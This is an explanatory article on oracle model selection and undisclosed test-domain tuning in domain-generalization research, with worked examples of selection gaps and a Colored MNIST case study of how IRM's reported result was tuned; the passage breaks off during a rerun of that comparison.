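# Choosing Models on the Test Domain: Oracle Selection and Undisclosed Tuning in Out-of-Distribution Research

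## Choosing a model when the test domain is unseen

Oracle selection means choosing among trained models by their accuracy on labelled data from the test domain, the data source on which researchers will evaluate the method. The practice matters most in work on out-of-distribution generalization, where the claim is that a model predicts well on data unlike its training data. Choosing a model with test labels uses information that the method should do without, so the score tends to be higher than a user of the method could expect. Some papers openly report such scores as an upper bound, while others don't say how they chose the model. Many later papers take their terms for model selection from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine training algorithms under three ways of choosing a model.

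### Domains, and training on several at once

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The task was the same everywhere, but pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

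Domain generalization is the problem of training on several domains to predict well on one that was absent from training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts of this kind, defines it as the case where the training and test domains have no member in common. The researcher has no data from the test domain, unlike in the neighbouring field of domain adaptation, where the researcher may train on unlabelled test-domain data.

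The simplest way to train on several domains is to pool them. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) searches for the model *f* with the smallest average error on the pooled examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its label and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. Zech and colleagues in effect did this with the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They scored the result by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

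Part of the explanation is that a network can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The source is informative because one hospital had nearly thirty times the pneumonia rate of the other. Ranking patients by their hospital's rate alone, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. ERM does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of the hospital, so the network learns whatever lowers the pooled error. When the researchers built training sets with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rate between the two sources, performance improved on new images from those sources but not on images from Indiana. They caution that other differences between hospitals may also have contributed. Networks trained on one hospital system alone did about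 as well in Indiana as on new images from their own system, although the Indiana estimate is imprecise because it includes only 39 pneumonia cases.

Researchers have designed many algorithms to discourage such shortcuts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called IRM, which penalizes features whose relation to the label changes between training domains.

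### Every score involves a choice among candidates

Training a network produces many candidate models. The researcher first fixes the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, the size of each learning step, or the weight of the penalty in IRM. Each combination gives a different model. Each run also produces checkpoints, saved states of the model at successive points in training, and the last may not be the best. Zech and colleagues, for instance, stopped training once three passes through the data had brought no improvement on a validation set. Model selection means choosing the hyperparameters, checkpoint or architecture from among these candidates.

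Every researcher has to select a model somehow, so a published accuracy reflects both the algorithm and the selection method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalization algorithm incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters. In their view, choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and like any learning problem it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

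In ordinary supervised learning that assumption is mild. The researcher splits the data at random into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidates and a test set for the final score. Zech and colleagues split the patients from NIH and Mount Sinai 70/10/20 in this way. Because the validation images are a random sample from the same data as the test images and were not used in training, a model's accuracy on them is a good estimate of its accuracy on the test set. If a model is right on 80% of such images overall, its measured accuracy will be within about 0.8 points of 80% in 95 out of 100 validation samples of 10,000 images. The candidate with the highest validation accuracy should therefore be at or near the top on the test set too.

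Researchers often make the training and test sets resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and that its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector can't shuffle its future patients into the training data. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the assurance that validation gives applies to future data drawn from the training distribution.

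Outside that distribution, validation can favor the wrong candidate. Suppose one pneumonia model relies on marks that identify the hospital and another uses only the lungs. The first may well win on held-out images from NIH and Mount Sinai and lose in Indiana. Validation can also fail to separate the candidates. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently on tests built to mimic deployment, so validation scores could not identify the better model. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

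*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so validation on the training domains can pick well even where it badly overstates the accuracy to expect. One of the datasets in that study consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, with and without tumour. Its in-distribution test set has 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides as the training data, which came from three hospitals. Its out-of-distribution test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital. A correlation between accuracy on these two sets would help anyone who can validate only on the first three hospitals. But the training data can't be used to determine whether the correlation holds for a particular set of candidates and a new domain, and Gulrajani and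 Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind every such selection method untestable.

### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define three rules for model selection, which they describe as often used but rarely distinguished.

In **training-domain validation**, the researcher sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts into one validation set and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on it. Researchers who use this rule assume that the test domain resembles the training domains. It is the common choice today. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, notes that most studies in its field select this way. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) holds back 20% of each training domain and states that no test-domain data was used for tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol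 of Domain Generalization* (2023) adopts the rule for fair comparison but adds that it may not be the best guide.

With *k* training domains, **leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains *k* models for each hyperparameter setting, leaving out a different domain each time, and scores each model on the domain it didn't see. The researcher picks the setting with the best average score and retrains with it on all *k* domains. The method assumes that training and test domains are drawn from one larger population of domains, so that performance on a held-out hospital, for example, is a fair indication of performance on a new one. It requires *k* training runs per setting and is less reliable when there are few domains. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that with two training domains, each model sees only one, and instead validates on a further distribution that matches neither the training nor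 the test data.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also uses a separate validation domain. Some of its experiments add a misleading correlation to the data, with a strength in the validation domain between those in the training and test domains. Selecting a model this way uses no test labels, but setting an intermediate strength requires some knowledge of the test domain, which a hospital would not have.

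In **test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, the researcher chooses the candidate with the highest accuracy on a validation set that follows the distribution of the test domain. The candidates are still trained only on the training domains, and the test labels are used to choose among them. The rule doesn't assume that the domains resemble one another, but it requires labelled data from the test domain, which the definition of domain generalization rules out. The clinical study calls such access unrealistic for tuning hyperparameters or deciding when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the rule as a valid way to benchmark, but they report results under it and limit how many candidates they may check against the test domain.

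Selecting a model by either of the other two rules is honest, because neither uses labelled data from the test domain, but it may still lead to a poor choice.

### The selection gap

A method's selection gap is its test-domain accuracy under oracle selection minus its test-domain accuracy under honest selection, with the algorithm, training data and pool of candidates held fixed. Reports of the gap need to name the honest rule, because training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out can pick different candidates. The gap is usually positive, but it can shrink or turn negative if the researcher checks only a few candidates against the test domain or selects using an unrepresentative sample of test data.

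Some invented figures show how the gap bears on a comparison between methods.

| | Honest selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| ERM baseline | 61% | 64% | 3 points |

The new method leads by 6 points when both methods use oracle selection, but by only 1 point when both use honest selection. The other 5 points come from selection alone, and equal the new method's gap between oracle and honest scores minus the baseline's gap. The worst comparison sets the new method's oracle score against the baseline's honest score. The lead is then 9 points, which counts the new method's entire gap as progress. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against this pairing in particular.

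### An oracle model is not oracle selection

Researchers in this field also use "oracle" for a model built with knowledge of the right feature. In the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues test on Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST in which colour predicts the label during training but is misleading at test time. They train one comparison network with ERM on greyscale copies of the images and label it "oracle". It reaches 73.0% accuracy on the test environment.

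The greyscale network is an oracle because its designers knew that colour was misleading and removed it before training. Its accuracy indicates how well a predictor can do from the shape of the digit. Oracle selection uses test accuracy to choose among ordinary models that all had access to colour, without changing their inputs or the algorithm. The accuracy of the chosen model indicates how good a model the search contained. The two kinds of oracle are independent. A researcher could tune the greyscale network's hyperparameters with or without test labels, and readers could not tell which from the word "oracle" beside its score.

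### Declared and undeclared use

Oracle selection is harmless when readers know about it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) examines whether quantities computed on the training distribution can pick out, from many finished training runs, one that loses little accuracy on altered images. Alongside its selectors, the paper reports the run that actually lost the least, labels it "Oracle OOD", and describes it as "a target-aware evaluation reference, not a deployable selector". That run's result shows how much room remains for a better selector, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for an achievement of the method.

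Undisclosed target tuning, which is oracle selection that a paper does not report, misleads readers into taking the paper's score as the accuracy to expect on a domain nobody has labelled. In the invented example, they would expect 70% where a user would get 62%. They would also credit the training algorithm with points that came from model selection, and they could not subtract those points because the paper gives no score for a model chosen without the test domain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) applies the same principle to robots, treating a claim of generalization as limited by the access to target data that the researchers have declared.

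Published papers often do not give enough detail to tell whether test data guided model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers in domain generalization do not describe how hyperparameters were chosen. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, reports a similar problem with evaluation protocols more broadly. Papers rarely describe the protocol well enough for anyone to reconstruct it, even though changing it moves the score about as much as swapping one reasonable model for another. These omissions do not prove that a researcher tuned on the test domain, which would take released code, an admission, or a rerun of the method with selection that does not use test data.

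## Why choosing on the test domain raises the score

Oracle selection raises the reported score through two effects. The reuse effect occurs when researchers use the same examples to pick the winner and to score it. The winner's luck on those examples then inflates its score, even when all the candidates are equally good. The information effect occurs because some candidates do better in the test domain than others, and only someone with test labels can see which. Scoring the winner on fresh test-domain examples removes the reuse effect but not the information effect, because the fresh examples come from the same domain.

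### Luck on a finite sample

Suppose twenty models are each right on 70% of images from the test domain, and a researcher scores all of them on the same 2,000 labelled images. Each measured accuracy varies around 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 1.0 point. The largest of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best of the twenty measured scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average, near 71.9%. The chosen model is no better than the other nineteen. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the same bias, noting that the test-set error of a model chosen for its low test-set error understates the true error, "sometimes substantially".

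The gain depends mostly on the number of images. It is 3.8 points with 500 images and just under 1 point with 8,000. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises *c* only to 2.51 and the gain to 2.6 points. The calculation overstates the gain because it assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images, and these shared failures move all the scores together without putting any one model ahead. If the measured scores have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the gain of 1.9 points shrinks to about 1.

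Researchers can avoid the reuse effect by choosing a model on one part of the labelled test-domain data and reporting its score on the other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split every domain in their benchmark this way, using 20% of the data to choose among 20 hyperparameter settings and the other 80% for training or final evaluation. Any luck the chosen setting had on the 20% does not carry over to the 80%, so their oracle scores contain no reuse effect.

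Luck can also lead a researcher to a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied this with ordinary validation, where all the data follow one distribution. They tuned a classifier to minimize cross-validation error on each of 1,000 synthetic datasets of 64 examples. On average, the cross-validation error fell with every tuning step, but the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise because the tuning was fitting peculiarities of the sample.

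They then compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen standard datasets. One version had a single setting for how sharply it distinguishes examples, and the other had a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so its best possible settings can't be worse. Yet the simple version was significantly better on most of the datasets and the flexible one on only one, because searching over more settings gave more chances to pick values that scored well by luck. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but the worse test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

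### Repeated use of one test set

In the example of the twenty models, the researcher trained all of them before scoring any. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive analysis, in which the researcher sees how earlier models scored before designing the next one. Research on a public benchmark is usually adaptive.

When models are fixed in advance, the margin of error on their test scores grows slowly with the number of models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard result that the probability of any of *k* scores being wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of test examples. With 2,000 examples, there is at least a 95% probability that all the scores are within 4.1 points of their true values for 20 models, and within 5.1 points for 1,000 models. The bound fails when the choice of a model depends on earlier scores,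 because the model is then no longer independent of the test examples.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how much choosing on held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and held out the other half for checking. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The kept attributes then voted on the label. With 500 attributes, this classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half.

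About 5% of random attributes, some 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by chance. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015, too weak for any single attribute to be useful. Summing 500 of them, however, shifts the vote towards the correct holdout label by about a third of the vote's standard deviation, so the vote is right 63% of the time. A researcher who tries many design changes and keeps each one that raised test-domain accuracy is in much the same position as this analyst.

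Blum and Hardt turned the idea into an attack on Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle scores submissions on part of a hidden test set for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final ranking. The attacker submits *k* lists of random labels, discards those that score worse than chance and takes a majority vote among the others. This raises the public score above chance by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), compared with √(log *k*/*n*) for a fixed batch. Doubling the bias takes four times as many submissions, whereas a fixed batch of 20 models would have to grow to 160,000. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, the final submission beat chance on the 4,000 used for the public leaderboard but not on the other 8,000.

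Ordinary researchers do far less harm than this attacker. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings across 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues of ImageNet, an image collection on which thousands of papers had reported results. The models ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected images. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition on photo quality. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public part of the test data than on the private part, but the difference was within the range of chance.

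Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a significant margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Competitors therefore never see small fluctuations and can't build on them. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last is in effect following the same rule. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later proved a stronger guarantee for a randomized version, with error shrinking as *n*^(−0.4) instead of *n*^(−1/3).

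Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two meanings of "overfitting". The first is the difference between the selected configuration's validation error and its test error, which they expect in any finite sample. The second, overtuning, occurs when the search replaces a configuration with one that has lower validation error but higher test error. They reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10% it was severe, meaning that the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. The rate ranged from almost none in one collection to more than half the runs in two others.

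These studies suggest that reuse is a modest problem on large test sets and a more serious one on small ones. But in all of them, models were chosen and then checked on similar data. Kaggle's private examples come from the same competition as its public ones, so a model with a good private score works on that competition's data. We can't tell from that score whether the competitor would have found the model without labels from that distribution.

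### What only the test labels reveal

Suppose now that the researcher has enough test-domain images to make luck negligible, and that the candidates really differ. A simple model, which nobody has fitted to a benchmark, illustrates how much choosing with the test-domain labels raises the score.

Suppose the true test-domain accuracies of the *k* candidates are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the spread. Oracle selection picks the best candidate, whose accuracy is on average μ + *c*·*s*.

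An honest researcher picks the candidate with the highest honest score, such as accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Let ρ be the correlation between this score and test-domain accuracy across the candidates. The winner's honest score is on average *c* standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is imperfect, its test-domain accuracy is on average only ρ·*c* standard deviations above the mean, so honest selection yields μ + ρ·*c*·*s*. The selection gap is the difference:

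gap = (μ + *c*·*s*) − (μ + ρ·*c*·*s*) = (1 − ρ)·*c*·*s*

Suppose 20 candidates have test scores with a mean of 60% and a spread *s* of 4 points. The oracle's choice averages 67.5%. With ρ = 0.5, the choice made by honest validation averages 63.7%, and the gap is 3.7 points. With ρ = −0.5, it averages 56.3%, worse than a random pick, and the gap is 11.2 points. The gap disappears if ρ = 1, because honest validation then ranks the candidates perfectly, or if *s* = 0, because all candidates then have the same test score.

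A negative correlation between training-domain and test-domain accuracy requires a shortcut that works in the training domains and reverses in the test domain, as colour does in Colored MNIST. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) believe such shortcuts are a major reason many methods score lower when models are chosen without test-domain data.

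Suppose the researcher chooses a model and reports its accuracy using the same 2,000 images. Measured accuracies then vary because the candidates differ (variance *s*²) and because of sampling error (variance σ², about 1.05 when accuracy is near 70%). The best measured score is on average *c*·√(*s*² + σ²) above the mean. A fraction *s*²/(*s*² + σ²) of that is a real advantage in the test domain, and the rest is due to sampling error.

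| Spread of true accuracy | Rise in reported score | Real advantage in the test domain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 point | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 points | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 points | 7.7 | 7.2 | 0.5 |

When the candidates differ as much as in the last row, splitting the test data would lower the reported score by only half a point. The other 7.2 points would remain however many fresh images from that domain were used for scoring. A paper can therefore truthfully state that it reports on a separate test split and still give a score that a user without test labels could not expect to reach.

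### How a wider spread wins

In the model, oracle selection can favor one method even when every method gets it, because it raises each method's score in proportion to the spread of that method's scores across settings. Suppose a new method and its baseline both average 60% across 20 settings, with spreads of 4 and 2 points. Under oracle selection the new method leads by 1.87 × (4 − 2), or 3.7 points, entirely because of its larger spread. It would still lead if its average were 3 points lower than the baseline's.

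The test-domain scores of new methods can often be expected to vary more than those of ERM. IRM, for instance, is the same as ERM when its penalty weight is zero, but it can behave very differently when the weight is large. A search over that weight adds candidates that are much better than ERM in some test domains and much worse in others, and oracle selection keeps only those that do well on the test domain at hand.

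A wide spread also helps an honest researcher if validation scores separate the good settings from the bad. The table compares the two methods for several values of ρ, assuming ρ is the same for both.

| Correlation ρ | New method's lead, oracle selection | New method's lead, honest selection | Difference of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
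| −0.5 | 3.7 | −1.9 | 5.6 |

The oracle result is the same in every row, so it does not show which row applies. If the correlations differ, the difference of gaps is *c*·[(1 − ρ₁)·*s*₁ − (1 − ρ₂)·*s*₂], where 1 is the new method and 2 is the baseline. The oracle then gives a further advantage to a method whose accuracy is harder to predict from the training domains. A method with more trials also gains. With a spread of 4 points, trying 100 settings instead of 20 adds 2.6 points under oracle selection.

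Cawley and Talbot found something similar within a single distribution. They compared three classifiers on thirteen datasets, each divided into training and test parts in up to 100 different ways. When they tuned each classifier afresh for every division, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, which is no real difference. Many published studies had instead tuned on only the first five divisions and applied the median setting to all of them, which takes less computation. When Cawley and Talbot tuned only one classifier this way, its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others. The difference was significant in a standard test, but they call it "entirely spurious".

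Using the procedure that needs less computation for all three classifiers did not make the comparison fair. The same classifier still ranked first, with an average rank of 1.54 against 2.23 for each of the others, although this difference was not statistically significant. The procedure favoured it significantly more than one of the other classifiers on five of the thirteen datasets. When its tuning was made noisier in a further experiment, the procedure hid its poor performance, so the classifier with the least reliable tuning gained the most.

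Some examples used for tuning reappeared in test sets, but this reuse was only part of the cause, because the bias remained when Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on synthetic data with no overlap. The median of five settings varies less than the single setting that a user with one training set would get, so the procedure gave the classifiers information that a user would lack. This mechanism differs from oracle selection because the domain did not change, and the size of the bias can't be applied to domain generalization. But the experiment shows that giving every method the same advantage can help some more than others.

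### Where the normal model fails

The formula can be badly wrong when the accuracies are far from normally distributed. Suppose 18 of 20 settings reach 70% and two collapse to 30% because training became unstable. The mean is 66% and the standard deviation is 12 points, so the formula predicts that the oracle will find a model at about 88%, although the best one available is at 70%. A large spread caused by failed runs therefore helps an oracle little, and a reader who has only the standard deviation across settings can't tell failures from rare successes. When successes are rare, the formula can predict too low a score. If each setting has a 5% chance of reaching 70% and otherwise gets 50%, the formula predicts about 59% for the best of 20, but the true average is about 63%.

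Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, but with a mean of 95% and a spread of 4 points, the formula gives 102%. Noisy labels can make the real maximum much lower than 100%.

A single correlation ρ between validation and test accuracy may not describe the candidates well. They may fall into two groups, one that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't. Within each group, better validation accuracy may go with better test accuracy, while the shortcut group as a whole does better in validation and worse in the test domain. The test accuracy of the model chosen by validation then depends mainly on which group contains the top validation score, and the overall ρ can be a poor guide to that. The value of ρ also depends on the size of the validation set, because a smaller set makes validation scores noisier and weakens their correlation with test accuracy.

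Finally, the formula treats the candidates as independent draws. Twenty checkpoints from one training run are often near-copies, so choosing among them raises the score less than choosing among twenty separately trained models with the same spread. Counting every checkpoint as a candidate would make both *k* and the predicted gap too large.

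## Colored MNIST: an invariance result tuned on its test environment

On Colored MNIST, choosing a model by its accuracy in the training domains favors the wrong one. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to show that IRM can ignore a shortcut that ERM uses. In their 2019 paper, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test environment, against 17.1% for ERM. Another group later reported that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings using accuracy on the test environment. The 2019 paper does not mention this.

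### Building the dataset

The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues prepare each image in four steps:

1. They give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. They flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. They copy the final label into a colour code and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
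4. They paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only the probability in the third step differs between environments, so the digit's shape has the same relation to the label in all of them. The colour usually agrees with the label in training but usually disagrees with it in the test environment.

Because of the label noise added in the second step, a model that uses shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time, and colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Without the noise, a network that read the digits perfectly would also predict the labels perfectly and would gain nothing from colour.

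### Why honest validation picks the wrong model

The accuracy of a few simple rules follows directly from these probabilities, assuming that a model can read every digit correctly.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Do the opposite of the colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |

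On held-out images from the training environments, a model that follows the colour averages 85% and a model that follows the shape averages 75%. Combining the two cues can't beat 85%, because whenever they disagree the colour is more likely to be right. Training-domain validation will therefore choose the colour model, and a larger validation set makes this mistake more likely. With only these two candidates, oracle selection would score 75% in the test environment and training-domain validation would score 10%, a selection gap of 65 points.

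Most trained networks fall somewhere between the two rules. Suppose a network follows the shape on a share *q* of the images where shape and colour indicate different labels, and follows the colour on the rest. Its accuracy on new images is 85 − 10*q* percent in the training environments and 10 + 65*q* percent in the test environment. Each one-point increase in accuracy in the training environments therefore comes with a 6.5-point drop in the test environment. Among such networks, the validation ranking is exactly the reverse of the test ranking, so ρ = −1 in the formula for the selection gap.

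Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation fails too. A model trained on the first environment and scored on the second gets 90% by following colour, and a model trained the other way round gets 80%. The average is again 85%, compared with 75% for a model that follows shape. Training on a single environment also removes the only evidence against colour, which is that its reliability changes between environments.

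The last row of the table shows a problem with oracle selection. A model that predicted the opposite of the label each colour usually had in training would score 90% in the test environment, well above the 75% that Arjovsky and colleagues give as the best possible accuracy for an invariant model. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores colour.

### What the IRMv1 penalty does

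The idea of IRM is to find a representation of the input such that one and the same classifier, placed on top of it, is the best possible classifier in every training environment. Solving this exactly is difficult, because each candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with an approximation, IRMv1, which minimizes

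Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w *R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.0.

Here Φ is the whole network, which outputs a score for each image, and *R*ᵉ is its average loss in training environment *e*. The classifier *w* is a number that multiplies the score and is fixed at 1.0. If *w* could vary, training could lower the penalty without changing any prediction, by shrinking Φ and enlarging *w* to match. The gradient measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in environment *e*. If it is zero in every environment, the same scale suits all of them. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

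A calculation shows how this penalizes colour. With logistic loss, the ideal score for a cue that is right with probability *p* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For colour, that is 1.39 in the first training environment and 2.20 in the second. The best single value for both is 1.73, which is too high in the first environment and too low in the second, so the gradient is nonzero in each. For shape, the ideal score is 1.10 in both environments, so the gradient is zero.

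| λ | Objective for the colour rule | Objective for the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 1.12 |

Training minimises the objective, so at λ = 1 it still favours the colour rule. The two rules tie when λ is about 19. The penalty needs a large weight to change which rule training favours because it squares the colour rule's gradients, which are already small (about 0.09 in size).

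Raising λ indefinitely is not safe either. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the dataset with two input bits, one for shape and one for colour. They shifted the flip probabilities of three training environments by up to half a percentage point to imitate the sampling error of a finite dataset. For small λ the results barely changed. Beyond a certain λ, the solution abruptly became the null predictor, which outputs zero for every input. With sampling noise, no useful predictor satisfies the invariance condition exactly, so a very strong penalty leaves only the null predictor.

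The 2019 experiments also changed λ during training. In the search ranges that Kamath and colleagues took from the original experiment, λ stays at 1 for a random number of steps between 50 and 250, out of 501, and then rises to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Before the increase, the network trains almost as it would under ERM. Ramé, Dancette and Cord, whose method uses a similar schedule, explain that this lets the network learn predictive features before the penalty starts to restrict them. In a plot of one of their runs, accuracy on the training environments fell after λ jumped, while accuracy on the test environment rose sharply.

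A researcher running IRM on this dataset has to choose λ, the step at which it rises, the network width, the learning rate and the strength of a general penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training environments is a misleading guide to λ and its timing, because the settings that reduce the model's reliance on colour also lower that accuracy.

### The 2019 result

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each network ten times and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation.

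| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

ERM behaved much as the calculation predicts. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is what a network would score if, on images where shape and color disagree, it followed shape about 11% of the time and color the rest. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the highest any model could reach on new images from two equally large training environments, so the network must have memorized some of the noisy labels.

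IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but 49.8 points higher in the test, within about 6 points of the greyscale network. The researchers also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's score in each environment. For a fully invariant network, the three curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but diverged at extreme scores, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples there.

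The standard deviations show how much the results vary when training is repeated, but not how the researchers chose the settings. Averaging over ten runs evens out any luck the winning configuration had with its random seed. It doesn't remove the information effect, because if test labels revealed which λ and which warm-up suppress colour, all ten runs benefit from that knowledge.

### Where the settings came from

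Arjovsky and colleagues do explain how they chose λ for another experiment in the same paper. They generated synthetic data from three training environments, with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5, and used the third to cross-validate λ. This is honest selection because the third environment is part of the training set. They give no selection procedure for Colored MNIST. In the caption to those results, they credit IRM with better generalization to the "new unseen test environment".

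According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training environments and the test environment, but picked the hyperparameters for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues conclude that this "significantly advantages IRMv1 over ERM".

Selecting models by their minimum accuracy over the three environments amounts to oracle selection for networks that use colour in the direction that holds in training. These networks always have their lowest accuracy in the test environment, so their minimum is their test accuracy. The rule is more cautious than picking the best test score in one respect, because it rules out networks that use colour in the opposite direction, which would do very badly in training.

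There is good reason to believe the account. Kamath and colleagues ran their experiments on a modified copy of the code that Arjovsky and colleagues released. They also thank all four IRM authors for useful discussions, and one of the four, Léon Bottou, contributed a derivation to their paper. The acknowledgment is not a public confirmation by the four, since it does not mention the tuning. Ramé and colleagues also write that a search had optimized IRM's penalty schedule, though they describe it as a grid search, which tries values at regular intervals, and do not state which data was used to choose the best values.

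Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four IRM authors, also wrote *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which appeared a year later and rejected oracle selection as a valid benchmarking method.

An ordinary hyperparameter search could not have found the IRM result. The IRM paper ends with a fictional conversation between two students, one of whom suggests using cross-validation to lower the penalty weight, λ, when a model has little capacity, and so "fall back to good old ERM". On Colored MNIST, choosing λ by cross-validated accuracy would lead back to ERM for a network of any size. To show that IRM could work there, the researchers needed either test labels or a way to choose λ that nobody had yet proposed. In 2021, Kamath and colleagues still knew of no principled way to choose it.

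### Rerunning the comparison without the oracle

To compare the two algorithms fairly, Kamath and colleagues drew 100 random configurations for each from the ranges of the original search and examined the whole distribution of results. They used squared error with the labels coded as −1 and +1, which gives the best shape-only predictor an expected test loss of 0.375 and the null predictor 0.5. In their two-bit version of the problem, ERM follows the colour and has a test loss of 0.985, about twice that of the null predictor.

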